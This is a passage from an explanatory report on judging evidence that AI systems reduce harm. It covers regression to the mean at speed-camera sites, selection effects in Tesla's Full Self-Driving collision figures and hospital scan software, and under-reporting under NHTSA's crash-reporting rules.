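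A longer baseline also helps when the record is consistently bad, because a high count that lasts for years is less likely to be due to chance. The table shows a junction that averaged 12 incidents a year throughout its baseline and had 7 in the year after installation.

| Years of baseline | Weight on the group average | Expected count, untreated | Naive gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
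| 1 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 42% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 10.7 | 42% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 11.3 | 42% | 38% |

A longer baseline helps only because it contains more incidents. The simulated sites in the highway guide had a five-year baseline and still improved by 30%, because even the worst 50 averaged fewer than seven crashes each in that time. The problem is greater for rarer harms. Hauer gives the example of a railway crossing that had two accidents in five years, in a group that averaged about 0.12 over the same period. The group average gets a weight of 0.81, compared with 0.96 for one year of data, and the estimate for the crossing is 0.48 accidents in five years. If the railway had then fitted a new warning system and had no accidents in the next five years, it could have reported a 100% reduction, even though no accidents would have been the most likely result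 without the new system.

Many of the harms that matter most for AI are rare. A company with 20 lorries may go years without a serious injury, so a five-year record of its serious crashes is a poor guide to its true rate.

### What happened with British speed cameras

Britain's speed cameras show how large the error can be in practice, because officials chose the sites partly for their bad records. *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) reports that the guidelines for new sites required at least eight injury collisions per kilometre in the previous three years, including four that were fatal or serious. Evaluators then often used much the same three years as the baseline.

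In June 2004 a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, reported 40% fewer deaths and serious injuries at camera sites. The evaluation behind this figure allowed for long-term trends but not for regression to the mean.

Mountain and colleagues made both corrections for 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. Fatal and serious collisions within 500 metres of the cameras had fallen by 34%. The researchers attributed 18 percentage points of this to regression, 5 to the national trend and only 11 to the cameras. The estimate of 11 points was so uncertain that the cameras may have had no effect, and 5 of the 11 came from drivers taking other roads, where they may have crashed instead. All injury collisions had fallen by 26%, but the researchers attributed 25 points of that to the cameras, since a slight national rise nearly cancelled a small regression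 effect. Regression was larger for serious collisions because they are much rarer, so chance has more influence on which sites look dangerous.

Other British evaluations found corrections of very different sizes. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reports an analysis of 216 urban sites from the national camera programme. In the York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025), statisticians at Newcastle University describe three regional studies. The figures in the first two rows below had already been adjusted for the national trend, while the regional corrections cover both trend and regression to the mean.

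| Cameras | Harm counted | Fall before correction | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 fixed urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 39% | 24% |
| 164 mobile urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 52% | 18% |
| 56 mobile sites, Northumbria | All casualties | 32% | 7% |
| 22 mobile sites, North Yorkshire, 2011–2014 | All casualties | 28% | 20% |
| 49 mobile sites, North Yorkshire, cameras since 2013 | All casualties | 38% | 36% |

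Regression to the mean probably affected the last result so little because the Newcastle team used five years of data for each period, whereas both periods in the earlier North Yorkshire study fell within 2011 to 2014. The authorities had also placed some of the cameras in response to residents' concerns, and those sites may not have had unusually bad records.

Allsop also found a more direct sign of regression. Six regional partnerships supplied counts of serious collisions or casualties for both the baseline period and the three years before it. The total rose from 757 to 910, while the national figure fell by about 3.5% a year. If the sites had followed the national trend, they would have had about 681 in the baseline period. About a quarter of the baseline count would therefore probably have disappeared even without cameras.

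Allsop nevertheless thinks the statistical correction for the 216 sites went too far, and quotes an analyst who would "gladly allow for regression" if only someone could supply the right mean to compare the sites with. The correction compared the sites with ordinary roads of similar length and traffic, but when engineers and police chose the sites, they had also looked for a history of speed-related collisions and places where no other remedy would work. Such roads may well be more dangerous than average even in an ordinary year.

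Speed measurements can be used to check the correction because they do not depend on the collision counts. On typical roads, the number of people killed or seriously injured varies roughly with the cube of average speed. Speeds at mobile urban sites fell by about 3.5%, which predicts a 10% fall in deaths and serious injuries, close to the 9.7% that Allsop obtained by applying the correction to the full programme. Speeds at fixed urban sites fell by about 16%, which predicts a 41% fall, well above the corrected 30%. The check supports the correction for mobile cameras but suggests that it was too severe for fixed ones. Allsop finally judged the reduction to be 35–40% at fixed urban sites and 15–30% at mobile ones, compared with uncorrected figures of 47% and 35%.

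The cameras therefore probably prevented serious harm, about 1,000 deaths and serious injuries a year by Allsop's estimate, but the headline figures exaggerated their effect. The error persisted after researchers knew how to correct it. A decade after the studies by Mountain and colleagues, TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* describes comparison with the years immediately before installation as a common mistake. The error also occurs outside Britain and with measures other than cameras. Srinivasan and colleagues compared 31 estimates from American road schemes with and without an Empirical Bayes correction. In 23, the simpler method, which adjusted only for traffic, gave the larger reduction, and in 13 of those it was more than 1.25 times as large.

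### When an organisation buys AI after a bad year

Cameras that use AI to spot drivers holding phones raise the same problem if the police put them on the roads with the most crashes. In-cab video systems and hospital alerts raise it too, but there the purchaser often makes the selection unintentionally. If companies tend to buy a monitoring system after a bad year, even a supplier that honestly reports the average result across all its customers will overstate the benefit. In the worked example, customers who all bought after a year with 12 incidents would have 33% fewer incidents on average the next year, even if the product did nothing.

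An Empirical Bayes correction would need records from organisations that did not buy the system. For a haulage company, these might be insurance claims from fleets of a similar size doing similar work. For a ward, they would be deaths on wards with similarly ill patients, since a stroke unit's death rate should not be expected to regress towards the hospital average. Such a correction can be routine; the Federal Highway Administration says Wisconsin includes it in every evaluation under its federally funded highway safety programme.

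A hospital that has only its own records can still avoid most of the error by leaving out the period that prompted the purchase. Transport Scotland says the baseline should ideally begin after the decision to install a camera, but that this rarely happens. In the worked example, if the city took a year to install its system, the junction would have had about 8 incidents during that year, which would be a fair baseline. When there is no such gap, the analyst can use the years before the bad spell. Allsop and a critic of speed cameras both used versions of this approach. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that the British transport department's head of statistics called the idea "straightforward and logical". Older data are less comparable, however, because traffic, patients and ways of recording harm have had longer to change.

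### Comparison sites

Untreated sites can show how much would have changed anyway. When Edinburgh lowered the speed limit on many streets to 20 mph, the collision rate fell by 42% on those streets, but it also fell by 35% on streets that stayed at 30 mph, according to *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK*. The study estimates the difference at 8%, with a margin of error from a 2% increase to an 18% reduction.

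Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an ordinary comparison group removes shared trends but not regression to the mean. If the treated ward had an exceptionally bad year and the comparison wards had normal ones, only the treated ward would be expected to improve through regression. The comparison wards need to have had equally bad years. A London study that Allsop describes did this for 77 camera sites by pairing each with an untreated site that had a similar collision history, traffic flow and length. It found 21% fewer fatal and serious collisions.

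Even this kind of matching can mislead if the untreated sites come from a safer group. Suppose the matched junction also had 12 incidents but belongs to a group that averages 2 a year instead of 4, with k still 4. We would expect only 5.3 incidents there the next year, compared with 8 at the treated junction. A system with no effect would appear to increase incidents by half. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, reduce this risk by modelling both how authorities chose camera sites in England and what determines collisions there. Their method gives a sound answer if either model is right, and they found a 15% reduction in collisions. Earlier estimates had ranged from no effect to a 55% reduction. The method can still fail if officials chose sites for a reason missing from the data.

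Another option is to count harms across the whole network instead of only where the system is in use. An evaluation in west London, also described by Allsop, compared all the area's main roads with those in the rest of London. Regression roughly cancels out across a whole network, because roads that had been unusually bad tend to improve while roads that had been unusually good tend to get worse. The estimated effect of speed cameras was a 6.4% reduction in serious collisions, after subtracting the effect of red-light cameras and an apparent increase on smaller roads. A hospital could do the same by reporting deaths on all its wards, including those without the alerts. However, a real benefit on two wards may be too small to see in the total, and regression would still distort the result if the whole hospital had been chosen because it had a bad year.

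### Using the timing of the change

An interrupted time series uses the timing of a change to separate the system's effect from changes already under way. The analyst fits a level and a slope to monthly counts from before the system arrived, projects them forward, and looks for a break when the system starts. If the bad spell ended some months earlier, the analyst can see that the counts were already falling before the system could have had any effect. But if the system arrives at the peak, the fitted line may slope upward and predict more harm, which makes the apparent gain larger.

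Hess and Polak used monthly accident data from Cambridgeshire, with a method designed to separate the effect of speed cameras from regression to the mean. Their initial analysis showed a fall of about 18%, and a more detailed one showed a 31% fall in injury accidents. A better analysis can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it. However, a time series alone cannot separate the effects of two changes that happen together. For example, a hospital that has had a bad year is likely to add nurses or review its procedures in the same month as it switches on the alerts.

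A staggered rollout introduces the system at different places on different dates. If deaths fall on each ward when its alerts begin, but not on the wards still waiting, a hospital-wide change is a less likely explanation. But if managers start with the worst ward and then move to whichever ward has just had a bad quarter, every introduction follows a peak in deaths, and regression will produce an apparent improvement each time.

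Choosing at random which sites get a system first makes it possible to separate the system's effect from regression to the mean. Suppose a hospital wants alerts on its 12 wards with the highest mortality but can equip only three each quarter. If it chooses the first three at random, the equipped and waiting wards should regress by about the same amount on average, so the difference in mortality between them gives an unbiased estimate of the alerts' effect. The hospital can still give priority to its worst wards, as long as chance decides the order among them. Randomised trials of medical AI rely on the same principle. With only 12 wards, the result may be very imprecise, and staff who move between wards may carry new habits to wards without the alerts.

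### Why fleet comparisons mostly avoid the error

Comparisons of Waymo with human drivers are largely free of regression to the mean. Waymo's cities were not chosen because their human drivers had just had an unusually bad year, and the human benchmark covers the same period as the robotaxi data or one close to it.

Regression to the mean also affects results picked out because they are unusually good. Suppose a robotaxi fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and, over the long run, averages four injury crashes a quarter in each of ten cities. By chance alone, the best city in a given quarter will have only about 1.3 on average. If the company advertises that city, it can use accurate figures to claim about two-thirds fewer crashes than human drivers. The next quarter there will probably be worse, just as crashes rose at the 50 best sites in the highway guide's simulation. The same applies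 in reverse to an unusually bad result, such as the IIHS figure for Austin.

Software updates can also turn a fleet study back into a before-and-after comparison. If a company changes its software after a cluster of incidents and then reports fewer of them, some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The company has a better case if it uses its logs to trace the incidents to a specific fault and repeated tests show that the update removed it, because a fault that recurs whenever the same situation arises is not bad luck. Without such evidence, a fair test would leave out the cluster that prompted the update and compare the old and new versions over periods chosen in advance. Similarly, a fair test of a city singled out as the best would use its results from the next quarter.

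## Selection effects in where, when and by whom the AI is used

Clinicians and drivers often decide for themselves when to use an AI system, and they tend to use it where they expect it to work. Comparing results with and without the AI can then show a gain that exists only because the AI was used in easier or otherwise different cases. This is called a selection effect. Unlike regression to the mean, it does not shrink as data accumulate, so even ten billion miles on dry, familiar roads are weak evidence about safety on icy roads.

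A hypothetical hospital shows how large the effect can be. It has 1,000 scans, of which 800 are routine and 200 are hard.

| Who reads every scan | Misses, routine scans | Misses, hard scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 16 (2%) | 20 (10%) | 36 |
| Software | 8 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 48 |

In practice, the clinicians accept the software's reading of all 800 routine scans and 20 of the 200 hard ones, and override it on the other 180. The software misses 12 of its 820 scans, or 1.5%, while the clinicians miss 18 of their 180, or 10%. In the hospital's records, the software would have 85% fewer misses per scan than the clinicians, although it would miss a third more than they would if both read every scan.

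Patients still benefit from this arrangement because misses fall from 36 to 30, so the hospital may be right to keep it. But if managers took the 85% at face value and stopped clinicians from overriding the software, misses would rise to 48.

The difficulty of a scan is a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether clinicians use the software and how likely a miss is. In driving, possible confounders include the road, the weather, the time of day and the driver.

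### Tesla's figures for North America

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The driver chooses when to switch it on and can take over at any time. The most detailed public evidence about FSD is Tesla's online dashboard, *Article 39*, named after the provision of European type-approval law under which the company is seeking exemptions from the usual rules. The FSD crash rates come from customers in North America, while the European data come from Tesla's own engineering drivers and have different weaknesses.

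The table gives the North American figures for January to October 2025. A major collision is one that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint. In the manual group, a person was driving a Tesla with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
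| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

Drivers used FSD disproportionately on highways, where collisions are rarest per mile. Ignoring this exaggerates the benefit:

FSD: 382 collisions ÷ 1,912 million miles = 0.20 per million miles

Manual: 12,668 ÷ 24,990 million miles = 0.51 per million miles

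Rate ratio: 0.20 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.39, or 61% fewer

At the manual collision rate for each class of road, the FSD miles would have produced about 753 collisions. The adjusted ratio is 382 ÷ 753, or 0.51, a reduction of 49%. Road class therefore accounts for about a fifth of the apparent gain. Splitting the data by quarter as well, to allow for the seasons, leaves the ratio at 0.51.

Tesla deserves credit for publishing the figures by road class, which makes this correction possible. It also states that the figures are still not corrected for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or the complexity of the situation, such as turns across traffic or construction zones. It accepts that these could influence when drivers switch FSD on, and describes its results as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Elsewhere on the same dashboard,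 however, it makes a causal claim by calling FSD "demonstrably safer than manual driving".

The cars may also differ, because the FSD figures cover only vehicles with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group's definition has no such limit. A person supervises FSD, so all these ratios measure the software and an attentive driver together.

### Comparing new cars with old ones

The dashboard also compares FSD with Teslas that lack active safety features, mainly early Model S and Model X cars. FSD's ratios fall to between 0.10 and 0.29 in this comparison. Tesla considers these cars the closest match to the average vehicle on public roads, which is more than 12 years old.

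Much of that difference has nothing to do with FSD. When people drove by hand, the newer cars, which have active safety features, had 0.51 major collisions per million miles, 57% fewer than the 1.18 for cars without those features. Some of that gap may be due to how the owners drive rather than to the safety features.

Researchers made a similar objection in June 2026, when Reuters reported on safety figures that Tesla had presented to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. On one slide, Tesla claimed that cars using FSD travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Researchers said this claim relied on the unrealistic assumption that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle on American roads and that each would be at least seven times safer than the car it replaced (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety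 data*). Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the comparison of a new fleet with an old one (newmobility.news, 2026, *Reuters*).

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted Tesla to give its data to a university for independent verification. An official at the Swedish Transport Agency said regulators "look beyond headline figures".

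The dashboard became public at the start of September, before an expected vote on EU-wide approval. Tesla said it had chosen to "open-source one of the key pieces of evidence" behind the Dutch approval, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The dashboard partly addresses the June criticism, because a comparison with newer Teslas driven by hand is much fairer than one with the average American car.

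### Tesla's engineering drivers in Europe

Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's work for Reuters found further problems in the European data, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla compared FSD cars driven by its professional engineering drivers, who know the system better, with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD mileage was too small to compare crash rates meaningfully, and Tesla relied instead on surrogate measures such as honking, indicator use and hard braking. It did not seek outside peer review. All seven researchers said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions for the article either.

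The dashboard figures support the objection about mileage. Tesla reports no major or minor collisions due to FSD's performance in Europe, over a distance it gives as 793,000 miles in the overview and 993,940 miles in the detailed study. Even over the longer distance, European owners driving by hand would be expected to have only about one collision, probably a minor one, and would have roughly a one in three chance of having none.

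Tesla's engineering drivers also had no collisions in 1.95 million miles of manual driving, while ordinary owners would have had about 2.3 collisions over the same distance. This difference is too small to prove that the engineering drivers are safer than the owners, but it is what we would expect if they were. It would be fairer to compare the engineering drivers' miles with FSD to their own miles without it, but they had no collisions in either, so that comparison cannot show a difference.

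A more basic flaw is that some of the surrogate measures depend partly on how the drivers were trained. Tesla trained the engineering drivers to use FSD with as little human input as possible, and only a person can sound the horn. These drivers used the horn 81% less per mile on highways and 87% less on other roads than ordinary owners did, but some of that reduction may reflect the training. Tesla argues that minimal driver input reveals FSD's true performance. That is a reasonable argument for measures the software controls, such as acceleration, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary owner would supervise the system.

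Automatic emergency braking is a better measure, although how well it predicts injuries is a separate question. On European highways, it activated 92% less often per mile with FSD than when owners drove by hand. On local access roads, however, the rate was 683 activations per million miles with FSD and 654 without it. The FSD figure comes from only 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, too few to show that FSD is worse there. Still, the difference between the two road types shows why a highway result should not be assumed to hold on residential streets.

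The North American results cover nearly two billion miles, involve ordinary customers and count actual collisions, so small mileage and the use of engineering drivers are not problems for them. The main doubt is whether the uncontrolled conditions could explain the gap.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced it in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. Suppose that heavy traffic is *a* times as common in manual driving as in driving with FSD, and that it makes a collision *b* times as likely. The most it can distort the rate ratio is a factor of

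B = ab ÷ (a + b − 1)

For a ratio below 1, the gap to explain is R = 1 ÷ ratio. If the two associations are equally strong, each must reach a value E at which the distortion equals the whole gap, so that E² ÷ (2E − 1) = R. Solving this gives

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For local roads, R is 1 ÷ 0.60, or 1.67, and E is 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67), or about 2.7. The last column of the table repeats the calculation using the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, to allow for chance.

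| Road class | Rate ratio | E-value | E-value at the upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.55 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Arterial | 0.31 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Urban collector | 0.50 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Local access | 0.60 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

An E-value of 2.7 means that, to explain away the result, a hidden factor would need to be about 2.7 times as common in manual driving and also make collisions about 2.7 times as likely. One association can be weaker if the other is stronger. The arterial result is much harder to explain away, since both associations would have to be about 5.9.

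These are minimum requirements, because the formula is based on the least favourable mix of conditions. For the local-road figure, that means hard conditions throughout manual driving and in 37% of driving with FSD. If hard conditions were instead present in 30% of manual miles and 10% of FSD miles, they would have to make collisions six times as likely to produce a ratio of 0.60. They could never produce a ratio of 0.31, because a factor three times as common in one group cannot lower the ratio below one-third.

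Road class gives an idea of how strong a real confounder can be in Tesla's data. Local access roads made up 2.6 times as large a share of manual miles as of FSD miles, and the manual collision rate on them was 4.7 times the highway rate. Yet adjusting for all four road classes changed the overall ratio only from 0.39 to 0.51, a factor of 1.29.

The E-value assumes a single hidden factor, but Tesla lists four: weather, darkness, traffic and complexity. If they acted independently, each would have to distort the ratio by a factor of only 1.14 to explain the whole local-road gap, compared with 1.34 for the arterial gap. The four may not all favour FSD, since drivers may also switch it on in heavy traffic or when they are tired. Still, it is easy to believe that together they could account for most of the 40% reduction on local roads, and considerably harder to believe that they account for the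 69% reduction on arterial roads.

The driver's condition may also contribute to the safety gap. On highways, Tesla's monitoring system detected fatigue 1.34 times per 1,000 miles of manual driving and 0.44 times per 1,000 miles with FSD. Tesla attributes this difference to FSD making driving less tiring, but drivers may also use FSD more when they are already alert. Under either explanation, the detected events are so rare that they could explain little of the safety gap by themselves.

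An E-value cannot show whether a hidden factor exists, and it does not account for mistakes in counting collisions or miles. Based on the calculation, supervised FSD likely had fewer major collisions than manual driving on arterial roads. For local roads, the evidence is also compatible with a small benefit or none.

### Mild places

Operators, like drivers, can choose easy conditions, for instance by starting in a dry city with wide streets. In Tesla's data, owners driving by hand in cars with active safety features had 38–45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America on the same class of road. That difference is about as large as the reduction associated with FSD on American highways and local roads. A company could therefore test a useless system in Europe, compare its results with those of American drivers, and appear to have prevented about 40% of major collisions.

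When Tesla compared North American FSD with European manual driving, most of the advantage disappeared. The ratio of FSD's collision rate to that of manual driving was 1.00 on highways, 0.96 on local access roads, 0.84 on urban collectors and 0.57 on arterials. Tesla's summary says FSD did better on every class of road, which is wrong for highways. But the comparison may be unfair to FSD. If European roads are safer by design, FSD would probably have fewer collisions there too.

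The North American ratios therefore give no reliable estimate of how many collisions FSD would prevent in Europe. A Greek regulator nevertheless cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" in support of approval, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla's safety report.

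Local benchmarks like Waymo's remove much of this problem for cities where the robotaxis already run. They do not show how safe the robotaxis will be in a new city, where snow or unfamiliar junctions may affect the software more than they affect human drivers. Jang (2026), *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examines this uncertainty for insurers that must set a price before a robotaxi service starts. More than 90% of the 116 million Waymo miles in the study came from three metropolitan areas, and each area's miles were spread across several software versions.

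Like the Empirical Bayes correction, Jang's method combines a city's own record with the results from other cities. In the four cities studied, the local record received only 12–46% of the weight. A new city has no record of its own, so its forecast depends entirely on how closely it resembles the others. Jang estimates that an operator would need about 12 cities before a learned measure of similarity detectably outperformed simpler methods.

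### Favourable dates and versions

A developer can also choose which months to report. In the first quarter of 2025, cars using FSD had 4 major collisions in 16.9 million miles on local access roads, 78% below the manual rate. In October they had 15 in 13.0 million miles, 12% above the manual rate. A company or its critics could accurately cite either figure, but the ten-month total, a 40% reduction, is far better evidence than either.

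Tesla's European test cars also moved from version 13 of the software to version 14 around October. If American customers received the new version at a similar time, it might have contributed to the worse result, but the result might also be chance. Readers cannot tell, because the dashboard does not break down collisions by software version.

The dashboard's studies cover different dates. Collision data run from January to October, figures for harsh acceleration and horn use from June to early September, and those for lane changes from early October to late November. Tesla says it froze the collision data in October for a validation process with the Dutch vehicle authority, but gives no reason for the other dates. Summer data are a poor basis for claims about winter driving. Choosing the same period for every measure before anyone sees the results would be a simple safeguard.

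Choosing which dataset to publish has a similar effect. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration told drivers that the figures on Tesla's website made its cars look safer than the data European regulators were reviewing, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext in August, before the dashboard became public. Regulators in six countries said they could not release FSD test or performance data because of trade-secret concerns, so at that time the public could see Tesla's figures but not the data regulators were using.

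### Comparing like with like

The first improvement would be to divide the data more finely, but Tesla says it cannot currently do this by traffic, weather, time of day or complexity for its whole fleet. Time of day should be the easiest to add, since the company already has daily collision counts. With finer data, Tesla could compare miles driven with FSD to manual miles on the same road, at the same hour and in the same weather. The safety claim should exclude conditions in which drivers almost never use FSD, because there would be too few FSD miles to compare.

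Drivers who use the system can differ from those who don't, even after matching on measured conditions. Comparing each driver's record with and without the system removes lasting differences, such as how careful the person generally is, but not differences that come from choices the driver makes from trip to trip. If someone uses FSD for a familiar commute and drives by hand on unfamiliar roads at night, the comparison is still between easy driving and hard driving.

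Tesla's study of lane changes goes partway towards such a comparison. It includes only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD, so the cars and owners are similar in both groups. On highways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, while manual driving had 528 in 106 million. FSD's collision rate per lane change was therefore 99% lower.

That result is far larger than the 52% reduction in minor collisions per mile on highways, and selection could explain part of the difference. Drivers can take over when a lane change looks dangerous, which leaves FSD with the easier ones. FSD may also change lanes when a person would not, and each extra, easy lane change lowers its collision rate per lane change without making the journey safer. Comparing similar owners therefore does not ensure that the lane changes are similar.

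A rule for counting crashes after disengagement, when the driver takes over or the system switches off, can correct part of this selection effect. If a collision counted against Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) only when the system was on at impact, a crash would be recorded as manual if the driver grabbed the wheel a second earlier. Tesla avoids most of this problem by counting a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

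Five seconds may still be too short. A car at 30 mph covers only about 67 metres in that time, so if a driver takes over 100 metres before a confusing junction and crashes there, the crash is counted as manual driving. NHTSA's Standing General Order uses 30 seconds when deciding which crashes companies must report. But a longer period also attributes to the system more crashes that the driver caused independently. Tesla could publish the ratio for periods of 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds. If it barely changed, the choice of rule would matter little. But no such rule can correct for a driver who switches FSD off well before a snowstorm.

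Drivers on fixed routes can't choose which roads they take. Tesla's engineering drivers completed 611 runs on set routes in six European cities. The company designed the routes to include many difficult situations. FSD passed about 99% of 233,021 tests, each an encounter with a feature such as a junction or crossing. A test counted as failed if the safety driver had to intervene. FSD failed 2,267 tests, or nearly four per run, though one intervention may have caused several failures. Tesla reports no safety-critical events.

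These tests are good evidence of how often FSD needs help on hard roads. They do not show whether FSD is safer than a human driver without results for people driving the same routes by hand. A safety driver was present, so the tests also cannot justify relying on FSD without supervision.

### Offering access at random

Randomly offering access is the best way to remove selection without forcing anyone to use the system. Tesla could take owners who do not have FSD, give it free to a random half and count every collision in both groups, whether FSD was on or not. Drivers given FSD could still use it only on easy roads, but both groups would contain the same mix of drivers and journeys.

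Suppose the offer raised the share of miles driven with FSD by 30 percentage points and the total collision rate fell by 9%. Each FSD mile would then have prevented about 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%, of the collisions expected in an average mile. This is correct only if access to FSD doesn't change safety while FSD is off. If drivers became less attentive or less practised when driving by hand, the 9% would still include that harm, but the 30% would no longer describe the FSD miles alone. The effect on total collisions is probably the more useful figure for a regulator deciding whether to allow the system.

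The design also makes disengagement rules unnecessary, because a collision counts the same whoever was in control. Its main disadvantage is that each group would need to drive roughly 3.7 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall in major collisions. Few companies could do this, but Tesla's manual fleet in North America drove 25 billion miles in ten months. If access made people drive more, Tesla would also have to report collisions per car, since a lower rate per mile could hide a higher total.

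The hospital could do the equivalent by making the software available on randomly chosen days and comparing all missed diagnoses on days with and without it. Clinicians could override it as usual. The trial would measure the benefit of clinicians and software working together, which in the example is 30 misses instead of 36.

### When chosen evidence can still inform

Choosing the best results can make evidence more or less informative, depending on how the random errors are distributed. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) finds this by comparing the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of randomly chosen results. If the errors are normally distributed (a bell curve), selection helps a reader who knows how the results were chosen.

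Suppose a system really reduces harm by 20% in each of ten cities, but each city's measured reduction has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the company publishes only the best city's figure, that figure will be about 35% on average. A reader who knows it is the best of ten can subtract 15 points. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 10 for a randomly chosen city, because the highest of ten such results varies less than a single result.

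The advantage disappears if the errors occasionally produce extremely favourable results. If the errors were exponentially distributed, with a longer upper tail, the best city's result would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 10 for a random city's. The best result would then be less informative than a random one, even to a reader who knew about the selection. Publishing all ten results would be better in either case. With normal errors, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 3 points.

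Readers can correct for this selection only if they know how many results the company had to choose from. The correction is zero if the company tested one city and 15 points if it tested ten. A regulator could solve this problem by making the company register its cities, dates and software versions before collecting the data.

Correcting for a choice of easy cases requires similar knowledge. If the hospital had recorded which scans were hard, it could weight the software's miss rates, 1% on easy scans and 20% on hard ones, by the number of scans of each kind and recover the true total of 48 misses. Even then, the 20% rate would be based on just 20 hard scans, and it would be too low if the clinicians had kept the hardest ones for themselves. Drivers choose mile by mile when to use FSD, and Tesla does not yet record its fleet data in a way that shows how they choose.

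## Reporting incentives and missing incidents

Suppose an AI system harms 100 people every year, and the share of harms reported falls from 60% in the first year to 40% in the second. Recorded harms would fall by a third, from 60 to 40, although people are no safer. Even if the true number rose to 120 in the second year, only 48 harms would be recorded, a fall of 20%.

Recorded harms can also rise because reporting has improved. If a hospital makes it easier for nurses to report mistakes, the share of harms recorded might rise from 40% to 60%. The count would then rise by half even if the actual number of harms did not change. A manager who rewards wards for low counts may therefore punish the ones that report most honestly.

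An analyst can correct for under-reporting that is known and stable, as Waymo tries to do for crashes by human drivers. Correcting is much harder when the share of incidents that gets reported changes because somebody benefits from the change.

### Who gains from silence

An operator that leaves an incident unreported has a better-looking record and gives a regulator one less reason to investigate, but it risks a penalty if the incident comes out some other way. Concealment is therefore most tempting when nobody else knows about the incident. A robotaxi that injures a pedestrian on a busy street will have witnesses, whereas a patient may never learn that software overlooked a tumour.

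Users and staff can have reasons to hide an AI system's role in an incident or to exaggerate it. A driver who was looking at a phone may not want to admit that a driver-assistance system was on, while one accused of causing a death may blame the system even if it was off. A nurse who followed bad advice from an AI may not report it for fear of discipline, while a colleague who dislikes the software may report all of its mistakes but few of the doctors'.

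Companies that collect more crash data can also look less safe. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla files about 85% of all reports on driver-assistance systems. Lambert believes Tesla's customers also drive the most miles with such systems, so its large share of the reports is not evidence that its cars are more dangerous.

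### What American companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets the current crash-reporting duties. It separates automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, from Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays fully engaged. For both, a crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

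| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after notice | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck, or a vehicle towed | The same, except that a tow alone does not count |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | None |

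Before the amendment, companies had to report automated vehicle crashes that caused any property damage, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. They had to report the worst crashes within one day. NHTSA also dropped most duplicate reports and the monthly forms that companies had to file even when they had nothing to report.

According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the new limits were meant to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. That is sensible for an agency looking for defects, but it means counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Automated vehicles are struck from behind far more often than they strike others, so a company's count could fall considerably in the second half of 2025 without any change in its driving. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 would first need to apply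 the new threshold to the old reports.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company's duty to report a crash begins only when it has "notice" of the crash. The order defines notice to include information in any form and from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, and a company must report an allegation even if it has not verified it. But a company has no duty to report a crash it never hears about.

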